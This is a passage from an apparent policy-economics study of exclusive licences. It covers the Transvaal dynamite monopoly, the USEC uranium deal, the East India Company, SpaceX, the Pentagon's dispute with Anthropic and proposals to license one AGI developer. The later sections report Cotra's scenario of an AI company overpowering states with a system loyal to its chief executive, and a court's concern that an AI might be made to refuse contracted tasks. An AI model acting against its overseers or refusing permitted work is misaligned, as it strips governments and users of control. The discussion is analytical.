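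The next year the Volksraad declared explosives a state monopoly. Britain's lawyers had advised that a monopoly run in good faith for the benefit of the state would not break the treaty. But in October 1893 the government appointed L. G. Vorstman, a director of Lippert's old company, as its sole agent for fifteen years. He could charge up to 95 shillings (£4.75) for a case of the main grade of dynamite. The state would receive 5 shillings a case and up to 20% of any profit left after costs and 8% interest on the capital. Vorstman had two and a half years to build factories, and until then the explosives could come from abroad.

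Nobel had been competing with Lippert for the market, but in 1894 it joined him. They set up the South African Explosives Company with 450,000 shares of £1. According to the newspaper account, the company sold 220,000 of these. It gave 182,500 to the French company as compensation, 25,000 to Lippert and 22,500 to a German lawyer for "services rendered". The Nobel trust thus had an interest in both the supply of explosives and the only firm allowed to sell them.

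In the example above, such a partnership would remove one of the two mark-ups. Prices did fall: Nobel had offered dynamite in Johannesburg at 100 shillings a case in 1890, and the new company charged between 85 and 87½. But prices had already been falling for other reasons, so the partnership may not have caused the drop. The partnership also gave the licensee less reason to replace imports, since one of its main backers made explosives in Europe.

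### The explosion at Braamfontein

On 15 February 1896, ten railway wagons of blasting gelatine, a powerful form of dynamite, arrived at Braamfontein station in Johannesburg. Fourie's *Die dinamietontploffing te Braamfontein op 19 Februarie 1896* uses the government's records to reconstruct what happened next. Most merchants accepted goods from 6 a.m. to 5 p.m., but Lippert, now the company's agent, accepted explosives only from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. When the carriers brought part of the load to his store at 3 p.m. on Monday, they found it shut and had to put the cases back on the train. Lippert refused to pay a £3 charge for the wasted work, and the carriers refused to unload any more until he did.

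The wagons stood unguarded among houses in the summer heat for three and a half days. On Wednesday afternoon, a shunting engine pushed its train through a wrongly set switch and into them. About 50 tonnes of gelatine exploded. Within a week people had counted 72 dead, besides four coffins of unidentifiable remains. The blast destroyed or badly damaged several hundred buildings, mostly in poor neighbourhoods nearby.

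The commission of inquiry's report, which appears in French as *Explosion de dynamite survenue le 19 février 1896, à Johannesburg (Transvaal)*, blames negligence by the railway, the carriers and the monopoly's agent. The commissioners thought the agent cared only about his staff's convenience. The railway had left the switch unlocked. Seven surviving cases also broke the law on packing explosives because the wood was too thin, the lids were badly fastened and there was no sawdust around the contents. But an expert testified that good gelatine should not have exploded from such a knock, and the commissioners could not determine the direct cause.

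The explosion counts against the idea that a hazard is easier to control with one licensee. The government had only one seller to supervise, but three companies handled the gelatine, and nobody was clearly in charge of it while they argued over £3. The monopoly did not create that danger, since competing importers would have used the same railway. But under the monopoly, a mine unhappy with Lippert's opening hours had no other dealer to use.

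The Commission d'enquête also noticed that the company did little manufacturing. The company imported its explosives from Europe and only packed them into cartridges. It even imported the wooden cases and the wood for repairing broken ones.

### What the monopoly cost

President Kruger opened the company's factory at Modderfontein, outside Johannesburg, on 22 October 1896, after the deadline had passed. The company claimed that it could make 80,000 cases a year, but the country needed about 200,000. Kruger's Executive Council gave the company another two and a half years, although the Volksraad had forbidden any change to the terms.

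Two official bodies examined the arrangement in 1897. One, a Volksraad commission, reported in February that the company made a profit of nearly £2 on each case it imported, of which the state received 5 shillings. The commission expected the country to import at least 430,000 more cases by the end of 1900. The state would earn £860,000 if it imported these itself, compared with £107,500 under the monopoly.

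Later that year an Industrial Commission, made up mostly of Kruger's own officials, put the excess charge at 40 to 45 shillings a case, or £400,000 to £450,000 a year on 200,000 cases. Fitzpatrick's *Three Years' Grace* reprints long extracts from the commission's report. The commissioners admired the buildings at Modderfontein but found that the factory had to import four tons of raw material for every ton of explosive it made. The government had wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers, but the firm it licensed needed more freight from abroad than before. The commissioners doubted that the factory could ever achieve its purpose.

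Fitzpatrick had been involved in a movement against Kruger and used the report against him. The historian Koorts, in *‘A mutually corrupt relationship’*, warns that much of the later writing on the monopoly repeated Britain's case for war with the Transvaal in 1899. She is writing about a British inquiry in 1900, which heard evidence that the company had bribed members of the Volksraad. The 1897 reports are harder to dismiss, because the Transvaal government appointed both bodies that wrote them and was embarrassed by the findings.

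The importance of the overcharge is debatable. *History of Dynamite Monopoly* argues that people exaggerated it, since cutting the price by 30 shillings a case would have saved a mine only about sixpence per ton in working costs. This argument holds better for rich mines than for poor ones. It also suggests that the high price did little to reduce the use of dynamite, because a mine that could work at a profit would go on blasting whatever the price. The monopoly therefore had most of the drawbacks of restricted output and few of the benefits.

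The monopoly may even have made the mines more dangerous. The Industrial Commission found that it kept out nearly all new inventions, and regretted that, after so many accidents, the mines could not properly test other, less dangerous explosives. The British maker of Roburite, one of the newer explosives, had been protesting against its exclusion since 1892.

The Industrial Commission recommended that the government take over the import of explosives at once and find out whether it could cancel the contract. According to Fitzpatrick, Kruger called the commission's chairman a traitor, and a new committee accepted the company's private assurances. The monopoly was still in force when war broke out.

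Britain had its own commercial interest in the dispute. In April 1897 its law officers, Webster and Finlay, advised in *Law Officers to Colonial Office* that the monopoly appeared to be a cover for favouring German suppliers over British ones. A few months later the British government learned that explosives from Nobel's factory in Scotland were also reaching the Transvaal, and it left the complaint about favouring German suppliers out of its next protest.

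### Uranium from Russian warheads

The United States used a similar arrangement a century later to reduce the danger from Soviet nuclear weapons. The uranium in a warhead is about 90% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, whereas fuel for a power station needs only about 4%. Russia agreed in February 1993 to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel over twenty years, and the United States agreed to buy the fuel.

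The Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* explains that the American and Russian governments each appointed an "executive agent" to carry out the deal through commercial contracts. The American agent was the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), then a government company, which ran the country's two uranium enrichment plants. No other American firm could buy the Russian material. The government sold USEC to private investors in 1998 and kept it as the American agent.

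USEC's plants made the same product it was buying from Russia. Suppose power companies pay $100 for a unit of enrichment. USEC can produce one more unit in its own plant for $60, because much of the plant's cost is fixed, or buy one from Russia for $80. It earns $40 on its own unit and $20 on the Russian one. The public is better off with the Russian unit if getting rid of that much weapons material is worth more than $20, but USEC earns nothing from that benefit.

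Falkenrath (1996) saw this conflict before the sale. Trade restrictions were also making it hard to pay Russia in full, and he thought USEC was emphasizing them to distract people from the conflict. In *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, Neff argued that the sale had made the future of the country's nuclear fuel supply depend on one private company, whose actions often worked against the agreement's public aims.

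The Arms Control Association's *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'* defends USEC and calls these allegations misleading. As the only American producer, USEC had the customers to absorb so much Russian fuel, stocks to cover any interruption and the money to finance an $8 billion programme. These advantages were real, but most of them came from the same market position that created the conflict of interest.

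By October 2000, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, USEC had paid Russia about $1.6 billion for fuel made from about 103 tonnes of weapons uranium, roughly a fifth of the total. Kudrik (1999) reports that USEC threatened in 1999 to resign as agent unless the government gave it $200 million in aid over two years. The threat was weak because the licence was valuable to USEC. The company stayed without the aid, and its officials conceded that keeping the role was in its long-term interest.

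The government had set up an Enrichment Oversight Committee, described in the U.S. Code (2014), to monitor the privatised company. In 2002 it also required USEC, under an agreement with the U.S. Department of Energy (2002), to order fuel made from at least 30 tonnes of weapons uranium in every year that it remained sole agent, provided Russia made it available. Officials could check compliance by counting, as with the quota on the sealing islands, so USEC's preference for its own plants mattered much less.

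The last Russian shipment arrived in December 2013, and all 500 tonnes had become reactor fuel. This was a considerable success for a deal with so many critics. Timbie's *Energy from Bombs*, a review of the deal's progress, credits the practical solutions officials found to the problems critics had identified. USEC's conflict of interest clearly did not ruin the deal, though nobody can say whether a public agent would have completed it faster.

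### From buyer to dependant

As its plants aged, USEC came to depend for its survival on the Russian uranium that had competed with them. Its plant at Paducah, Kentucky, had been running since 1952 and needed far more electricity than its competitors did, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *USEC Fact Sheet* (2013). In terms of the example, its cost per unit had risen from $60 to more than the price of the Russian product. USEC spent years trying to develop modern centrifuges to replace its old plants, but had no commercial centrifuge plant ready when it stopped enriching uranium at Paducah in 2013.

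The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and came out of it that September as Centrus Energy. It no longer had an exclusive right to import Russian uranium, but it still had a contract with Tenex, the Russian state company that had been its partner in the warhead deal. For the next decade it mostly resold enrichment it bought from others, and Tenex was its largest supplier.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium starting in August 2024. The ban would have left Centrus unable to fill many of its orders, so the company needed waivers, which the law allows only until the end of 2027. Russia then imposed its own restrictions in November 2024, and Centrus's Russian supplier, Tenex, had to obtain permission for individual shipments to the United States. Either government could now cut off Centrus's main supply.

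Centrus has run a small set of centrifuges in Ohio since 2023, and in January 2026 the Energy Department awarded it $900 million towards a larger plant that will take years to build. The government is now paying to recreate a capacity that the country's only enrichment company gave up while it had cheap fuel from abroad. The government could instead have paid to keep old plants open, and for a time it did. The GAO reports that in 2000 the Energy Department set aside $630 million, partly to keep USEC's second plant, in Ohio, ready to restart for five years, but this provided a backup only while the old plant was worth restarting.

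### What a frontier AI developer buys

A frontier developer depends on a longer chain of suppliers than either of these firms. It needs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and sometimes as much electricity as a large power station produces.

| What the developer needs | Main suppliers | How easily it could switch |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, with Google, Amazon and AMD as alternatives | Possible, but its software needs rewriting |
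| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Very hard for the newest chips |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands | No other company sells them |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Limited by the output of all three |
| Cloud capacity | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and smaller firms | Possible, but large contracts last for years |
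| Electricity | Local power companies, or generators on site | A new grid connection can take years |

ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print patterns on silicon. Each one costs around $200 million, and chip factories rely on ASML's engineers to keep the machines running.

If every supplier were a monopolist and simply set a price, sales would fall quickly as suppliers were added. In the example at the start of this section, each extra monopolist halves the number of units sold. With a machine maker, a chip manufacturer, a chip designer and a licensed developer, the public would buy only 5 units, at £95 each. The developer would get £25 of the chain's total profit of £375.

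The real chain works better than that because the companies sign long contracts, pay in advance and share their plans. Much of the money still seems to stay with the suppliers, judging by their gross margins (the share of sales left after the direct cost of making the product). Nvidia's gross margin was above 70% in its financial year to January 2026, TSMC's was about 60% in 2025, and ASML's was just over half. Some of this pays for research, so it isn't all monopoly rent.

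Shortages can hurt a developer as much as high prices. SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that customers had already reserved all the memory it would make in 2026. A developer that has built a data centre but cannot get memory for its chips is in much the same position as the factory without chemicals.

### Could a supplier hold up a licensed developer?

Suppliers would be tempted to exploit a developer with an exclusive licence, because it would have monopoly profits to share and its licence might oblige it to keep providing a service that hospitals or government departments had come to rely on. A supplier could ask for higher prices, a stake in the company or early use of the developer's models. It could also stop the licensed activity altogether by refusing to deliver.

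The most awkward suppliers are those that compete with their customers. Google designs AI chips and rents them out, but it also trains its own models. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. This makes sense while both firms can train models. If the government licensed only Anthropic, Google would be shut out of the market while still supplying the licensed firm, and it might prefer to see the licence fail.

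A sole developer would also be an important customer. If nobody else could lawfully train the most advanced models, chip makers would have fewer buyers, and the developer could make Nvidia compete with Google or Amazon for its orders. Developers already spread their orders. OpenAI relied on Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025 and has since signed large contracts with others, including Oracle and Amazon. Spreading orders gives a developer some protection from chip designers and cloud companies, but not much from TSMC, because TSMC manufactures nearly all of the competing designs.

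### Using the supplier to enforce the licence

The same dependence could help a government enforce the licence, because it is easier to watch a few suppliers than to search every data centre in the world. The Transvaal enforced its explosives monopoly this way. Explosives were bulky and imported, so the government could shut out Nobel and Roburite by refusing import permits, without searching the mines. A government that licensed one AI developer could likewise require chip makers and cloud companies to refuse large orders from anyone else. The section on licensing a single developer discusses going further by steering chips to one favoured project.

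Governments already use parts of the AI supply chain like this. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the Netherlands has not let ASML ship its most advanced chipmaking machines there. The controls on machines have worked better, because a machine the size of a bus is hard to hide and its owner needs the maker's help to run it. Thousands of chips, by contrast, fit in a shipping container, and a buyer can resell them several times or rent them to someone in another country.

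Smugglers have taken advantage of this. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

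Whether such leaks matter depends on how many chips a dangerous system requires. Suppose suppliers deliver two million chips a year and 2% of them, or 40,000, leak. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips, an unlicensed group would need to collect every leaked chip for two and a half years. If better methods reduce the requirement to 30,000, one year's leakage is enough. Controls on suppliers therefore delay unlicensed groups, but the delay shrinks as training becomes more efficient. The controls also don't affect chips that people already own.

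A supplier may be reluctant to enforce restrictions because it loses a sale each time it refuses an order, and Nvidia has argued publicly against several of the export limits. The government may also come to want the revenue. On the day that prosecutors announced the smuggling case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip that was among the smuggled goods, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The government would then earn more by restricting the trade less, as did the Swedish towns that kept the profits on spirits.

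A government's power over suppliers also depends on where they are based. The United States can fine or prosecute Nvidia, an American company, and it has some power over TSMC and ASML because both use American technology. It still needs cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose governments have their own interests. A smaller country that licensed a single AI developer would have almost no power over any of these companies, and a decision in Washington could cut off its developer's supply of chips.

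## When the state comes to depend on its licensee

The case for an exclusive licence assumes that the government can correct or dismiss a bad licensee. Charter value, for example, makes a firm careful only if the firm believes it could lose the licence. A government may have that power at first and then lose it. The British state had to rescue the East India Company in 1773, three years after a disastrous famine in the territory the company taxed. The company continued to govern in India for another 85 years.

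### How a government loses the power to dismiss

Suppose the town in the earlier ferry example once ran its own boat. After it licenses a private owner, its boatmen retire, and ten years later nobody at the town hall can sail a ferry or tell whether its hull is sound. A government has lost in-house expertise when it no longer employs people who could do the work or judge it. Fiscal reliance means the government has come to need the money the licensee brings in. If the town pays its teachers out of the ferry's licence fee, revoking the licence puts the school at risk.

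A firm captures officials when the people who supervise it come to serve its interests, because of bribes, shares or the hope of a job. A councillor who owns part of the ferry loses money if he votes to close it. There may also be no other firm to replace the licensee. The town's other ferrymen sold their boats when the law shut them out, and the incumbent has the advantages at renewal described earlier. An exclusive licence tends to cause this lack of alternatives by itself, since it forbids anyone else to practise the trade.

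### From royal favour to public creditor

Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave the East India Company the sole English right to trade with Asia for fifteen years. The Crown could end the grant early, on two years' notice, if the trade proved bad for the realm. It had little to lose by ending it because other merchants could also sail to India, and in 1635 Charles I licensed a rival group. The Crown had much less control over what the company did once its ships arrived. Marcuzzi and Terzi note in *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) that the company could make treaties, govern territory, hold courts and wage war.

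The company protected itself by winning support in Parliament. In the 1690s an inquiry found that it had been bribing politicians with its own shares. Marcuzzi and Terzi report that when Parliament rejected a proposal to put the company's possessions under the Crown, nearly a quarter of MPs held company stock, which would have lost much of its value if the proposal had passed.

The East India Company also lent money to the state. In 1698, after an expensive war with France, Parliament in effect auctioned the Asian trade. The company offered to lend £700,000 at 4% interest, but a rival group offered £2 million at 8% and won. The state could still replace its licensee, at least in principle. But the old company had the forts, staff and contacts in India, and it bought £315,000 of the new company's stock so that it could keep trading. The two firms soon merged. After the united company lent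 another £1.2 million in 1708, the government could end the company's privileges only by giving three years' notice and repaying £3.2 million.

That debt made it difficult, but not impossible, for the government to dismiss the company. In 1730 other merchants offered to lend the government the whole sum and open the trade to anyone who paid for a licence. The company kept its monopoly, but to fend off the offer it had to pay the government £200,000 and accept a lower interest rate.

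### Taxes, famine and rescue

In 1765, after the East India Company's army had beaten his forces, the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. British ministers argued that land won with the help of British forces belonged to the Crown. But they had nobody in Bengal who could collect taxes, and a letter took about six months to get there. In 1767 they left the company in charge in return for £400,000 a year, which gave the Treasury an interest in how much tax the company could raise.

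The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, thought a third of the population had died, which would be around 10 million people. Some modern historians put the figure far lower. Hastings told the directors in London that tax collections in 1771 had nevertheless exceeded those of 1768, because officials had kept them up by force. The British government did nothing to stop this. It learned of events months late, had no staff of its own in the province, and was still receiving its £400,000.

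The company's own finances then failed. It had spent heavily on its army, paid large dividends and filled its warehouses with tea it could not sell. When a banking crisis in 1772 made the Bank of England reluctant to lend it more, the directors asked the government for help.

Parliament could dictate terms to the nearly bankrupt company, but it did not dare let the company fail. The politician Thomas Pownall equated its collapse with "the ruin of the whole edifice of the British Empire". Parliament therefore lent the company £1.4 million and, until it repaid the loan, capped its dividend at 6% and waived its annual payment.

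The Regulating Act of 1773 named Warren Hastings as governor-general and four councillors to run Bengal with him, set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India. The men it named proved hard to control. Three of the councillors came out from England, quarrelled with Hastings, and outvoted him for two years.

In 1783 Charles James Fox's government tried to hand control of the company to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company replied that its territories were its legal property, even though Britain had spent enormous sums defending them. The House of Lords rejected the bill, and the king dismissed the ministry. The company's friends contributed to the defeat, but many people also feared that politicians would use well-paid jobs in India to buy votes at home. They distrusted control by politicians, the most obvious alternative, as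 much as they distrusted the company.

William Pitt's Act of 1784 succeeded because it took less from the company. A new Board of Control, made up of ministers and other royal advisers, could read and change the company's orders on war, taxation and government, and the Crown could recall its officials. The company kept control of its trade and most of its appointments. According to Marcuzzi and Terzi, the Act passed only "with the assent of the corporation".

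### Losing the trade but keeping the government

When the charter came up for renewal in 1813, Parliament opened the Indian trade to other British merchants. Napoleon had shut many of them out of Europe, and those in ports such as Liverpool and Glasgow were lobbying for new markets. The company kept its monopoly of trade with China and continued to govern its Indian territory. In 1833 Parliament ended the China monopoly too and made the company stop trading. Indian taxpayers funded a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% a year for shareholders. Parliament left the company to govern its Indian territory for another twenty years.

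The company lost that role only after 1857, when a rebellion that began among its Indian soldiers spread across northern India. An Act of 1858 transferred its territories to the Crown. Marcuzzi and Terzi attribute the takeover to the mounting costs of "unregulated corporate power". That description fits the 1760s better, because by the 1850s ministers had been supervising the company for more than seventy years.

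### When a threat to revoke is credible

A threat to revoke a licence is credible only if someone else can do the work, and it also matters how soon they can start. Suppose a ferry is worth £1 million a year to a town, and the operator's licence has ten years left. A more careful operator would be worth an extra £200,000 a year, but the town would have no ferry until that operator was ready.

| Time until a replacement is running | Loss while there is no ferry | Gain over the rest of the ten years | Should the town revoke? |
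|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | £0.5 million | £1.9 million | Yes |
| 1 year | £1 million | £1.8 million | Yes |
| 2 years | £2 million | £1.6 million | No |
| 5 years | £5 million | £1 million | No |

The threat stops being credible when a replacement would take more than 20 months. An owner who knows this can be careless without much fear. If the town kept a spare boat and part of a crew, it would cut the wait from two years to one, and the threat would be credible again even if the spare boat were never used.

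The East India Company's history fits this rule in one respect. Parliament took away the company's trade, which other merchants were ready to carry on, but for decades let it keep governing, which no other British body was equipped to do. The same legislature made both decisions about the same firm, so differences in the company's political influence cannot easily explain why it lost one role and kept the other.

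The rule explains the rescue of 1773 better than it explains the next 85 years. When the Crown finally took over, it kept most of the company's officials and regiments. It could probably have done the same in 1833, but by then it had less reason to take over because the Board of Control already let ministers overrule the directors. A government therefore needs someone else who can do the work before it can credibly threaten to replace a firm, but it may leave the firm in place for many other reasons, including convenience.

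### SpaceX and the space station

A government can also become dependent on a firm that has no exclusive licence. Marcuzzi and Terzi calculate that SpaceX launched close to 80% of all the mass that reached orbit in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2014. It accounted for 94% of American launches by mass.

They attribute this growth to a change in the economics of rockets. A reusable rocket costs a great deal to develop and pays off only if it flies often, but for decades there were too few customers for that. SpaceX created its own demand with Starlink, a satellite internet network that accounted for 72% of its launches in 2025. Frequent flights lowered its costs, and Starlink's revenue paid for further development.

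The 80% figure overstates how much others rely on SpaceX, since most of those launches carried its own satellites. A better measure is what the US government could not do without SpaceX. After NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, it had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft for nine years. It paid both SpaceX and Boeing to develop replacements so that it would never depend on one firm. But Boeing's capsule had thruster problems on its first crewed flight, in 2024, and NASA brought it back without the crew. That left SpaceX's Dragon as the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station.

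In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts. Musk answered that he would take Dragon out of service, then withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed the contracts and decided most were too important to cancel. Carrying out either threat would have seriously harmed the side that made it. The government still had some leverage as one of SpaceX's largest customers, but it could not drop the company without losing its own way of reaching the station.

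Marcuzzi and Terzi add that competition between states makes governments reluctant to restrain a dominant firm. Britain feared losing ground to rival European powers if it weakened the East India Company, and Washington fears falling behind China in space. Marcuzzi and Terzi therefore recommend paying for alternatives early, even at a higher price. NASA's experience with Boeing shows that a government can pay two suppliers and still end up with only one. American alternatives to SpaceX may be improving, though. Blue Origin recovered the booster of a large orbital rocket in November 2025, about ten years after SpaceX first did so.

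### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon had several suppliers when it fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic held a contract rather than a licence, so the government's equivalent of revoking a licence was to stop buying from the company.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon developed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous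 warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. The restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or alter or shut down a copy already in service.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that he "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave it until 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions or name it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

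Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

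A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain designation, made under a different law. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and in November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

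Meanwhile the Pentagon slowly carried out its threat. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The six-month deadline had just passed, and Claude was still in use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a hurried effort to transfer the classified work.

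After the September ruling, a spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Sources told the BBC that staff had been using Claude for intelligence analysis and for operations against Iran until the week before, in a report carried by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The report quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, who thought the delay was due to how deeply engineers had built Claude into Maven, the Pentagon's main system for organising intelligence.

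The Pentagon's switch from Claude to other models took about seven months, even with several capable competitors. It could keep using Claude during that time because it already had working copies that Anthropic could not switch off. SpaceX, by contrast, operates Dragon itself and could have stopped flying it. A government that holds a copy of an AI model is in a stronger position than one that reaches the model through the developer's computers, though it still needs the developer for the next version.

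If Anthropic had held an exclusive licence, Hegseth would have had no other supplier to mention. He would have had to accept the restrictions, force the company to comply or wait for Congress to change the law. Whether that would have been better depends partly on who was right about the restrictions. The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. But the case also shows that a government can use its power of dismissal to get rid of safeguards. Hegseth said the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so competition among suppliers made it easier to avoid those limits.

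### Whether the government should own shares

Some writers suggest that a government could keep some control over an indispensable firm by owning part of it. In June 2026 Marcuzzi and Terzi proposed that the United States consider small stakes in dominant space companies, with rights over strategic decisions but not daily operations. They also suggest appointing government directors to the boards of such firms, and cite a similar 2026 proposal by Falkenrath. They think the problem they describe may also arise in AI. The two industries already overlap, since SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of Grok.

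The United States set a recent precedent in August 2025, when the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The deal made the government one of Intel's largest shareholders but gave it almost no control, because it got no seat on the board and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

A stake gives the government a financial interest in the firm. In the earlier example of a town that received all the profit from a harmful product, limiting sales to the best quantity for society cost the town £400 a year. A government with a 10% stake would lose £40 a year, and one with a 50% stake would lose £200. Taxes on profit already create the same conflict, but shares add to it. Shares also make revocation more expensive. If a licensed AI developer were worth $500 billion, mostly because of its licence, a government that owned a tenth of the shares would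 lose close to $50 billion by revoking the licence.

An ordinary minority stake in the licensed firm would give a government more conflict of interest than control. Any control would come from special rights attached to the shares, and a government can obtain those without a claim on profit. A golden share, for instance, lets a government veto certain decisions, such as moving a factory abroad, but need not pay a dividend. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. A government could also write such vetoes into the licence.

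### Could an AI company overpower a state?

Musk and Anthropic could each refuse to serve the US government, but neither could have defeated it. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) that a future AI company might be able to.

She starts from the premise that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use it to find security flaws before attackers do, and armies may come to rely on it against other armies' AI. The leading companies are now only a few months apart, so a government that distrusts one of them can use another's system for protection. But if AI takes over most AI research and speeds it up enormously, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in capability. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress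 at today's pace.

The leading company's system might then be so far ahead that no other system could check it or defend against it. If the police and armed forces relied on that system, and the company had trained it to be loyal to its chief executive, the system could act against them. The company might also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

An exclusive licence could create, by law, an extreme case of having no replacement firm. If only one company may train the most capable systems, the government cannot check what that company has built against a comparable system from anyone else.

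Grogan (*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, 2026) argues that no company can keep such a lead, because rivals have repeatedly matched expensive models at much lower cost and released their own for anyone to run. Cotra accepts that today's leads are short. But rivals caught up in a period when people did most of the research, so their record is weak evidence of what would happen if AI did it.

A more serious objection is that a government would act before any company became that powerful. AI companies need buildings, electricity and chips, all of which a state can seize or cut off, and Hegseth threatened compulsion over a dispute about contract terms. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, expects governments to nationalise AI companies partly or fully, which would concentrate power in the executive instead.

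The state's power to seize the company makes a corporate takeover less likely, but only if officials recognise the danger in time. A company could develop its most capable system in private, and a government that had lost its own experts might have to ask the company how dangerous the system was. A seizure would also be of limited use if the engineers refused to work for the state. In 1858, by contrast, most of the East India Company's staff carried on under the Crown. Nick Bostrom's proposed safeguards against expropriation, discussed in the next section, would make a seizure harder still.

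Cotra rejects keeping several companies level, because a close race leaves each less time for safety work. She prefers two rules. The first would require companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, so that nobody has a secret advantage. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. The first rule conflicts with keeping hazardous models away from dangerous users. Both rules need an independent body that understands a company's systems well enough to check whether it has complied.

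## Licensing a single developer of advanced AI

No company holds an exclusive licence to develop advanced AI, but several writers have described how a government might create something close to one. Most focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Their plans differ over who would own the developer, how the government would restrain rival developers, and whether the developer would also decide who may use its systems.

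### A company that anyone can invest in

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, comes closest to proposing an exclusive licence. He imagines an American company, AGI Corp, whose shares trade on the stock market. People and governments anywhere, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country. A country with a stake in the first AGI might have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it.

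Some shares would carry more votes than others. Bostrom's example has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share. Anyone could buy the lowest class, but the company might reserve the others for citizens of countries that had agreed to a set of AI rules. If it issued 800 million, 190 million and 10 million shares of the three classes, holders of the top class would receive 1% of the profit and have 79% of the votes. Foreign investors could own most of AGI Corp and have little say in what it did. Bostrom would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread.

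Governments could help AGI Corp get far ahead by giving it subsidies, tax breaks and waivers from regulation, and by restricting its rivals' access to advanced chips. The company could also buy its competitors if the US government agreed not to enforce antitrust law, which normally stops mergers that create a monopoly. In the strictest version, the United States would make it illegal to run an AGI project without a licence and would license only AGI Corp.

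The company would then hold the right to operate and, in Bostrom's account, would also decide which products to develop, whom to sell them to and on what terms. The government could still block a dangerous product, or halt development until the company met safety standards.

He takes no side on whether there should be one such company or several. If AGI resembles earlier technologies, he expects competition to bring faster progress and lower prices. But if AGI might escape human control, the leading developer may need to pause at a critical point to test its safeguards, which is hard to do with competitors close behind. With several companies, the plan would no longer include the mergers or the help against competitors, and the industry would look much like today's.

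AGI Corp might be a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh against profit. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025. OpenAI also used to cap its investors' profits, as the Swedish liquor companies did. Gothenburg's shareholders could earn up to 6% a year, while OpenAI's first outside investors, in 2019, could earn up to 100 times what they put in. A cap that high leaves investors with a strong interest in growth, and OpenAI dropped it when it reorganised in 2025. The public purpose is also a weak restraint, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting it.

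### Protecting the company from its own government

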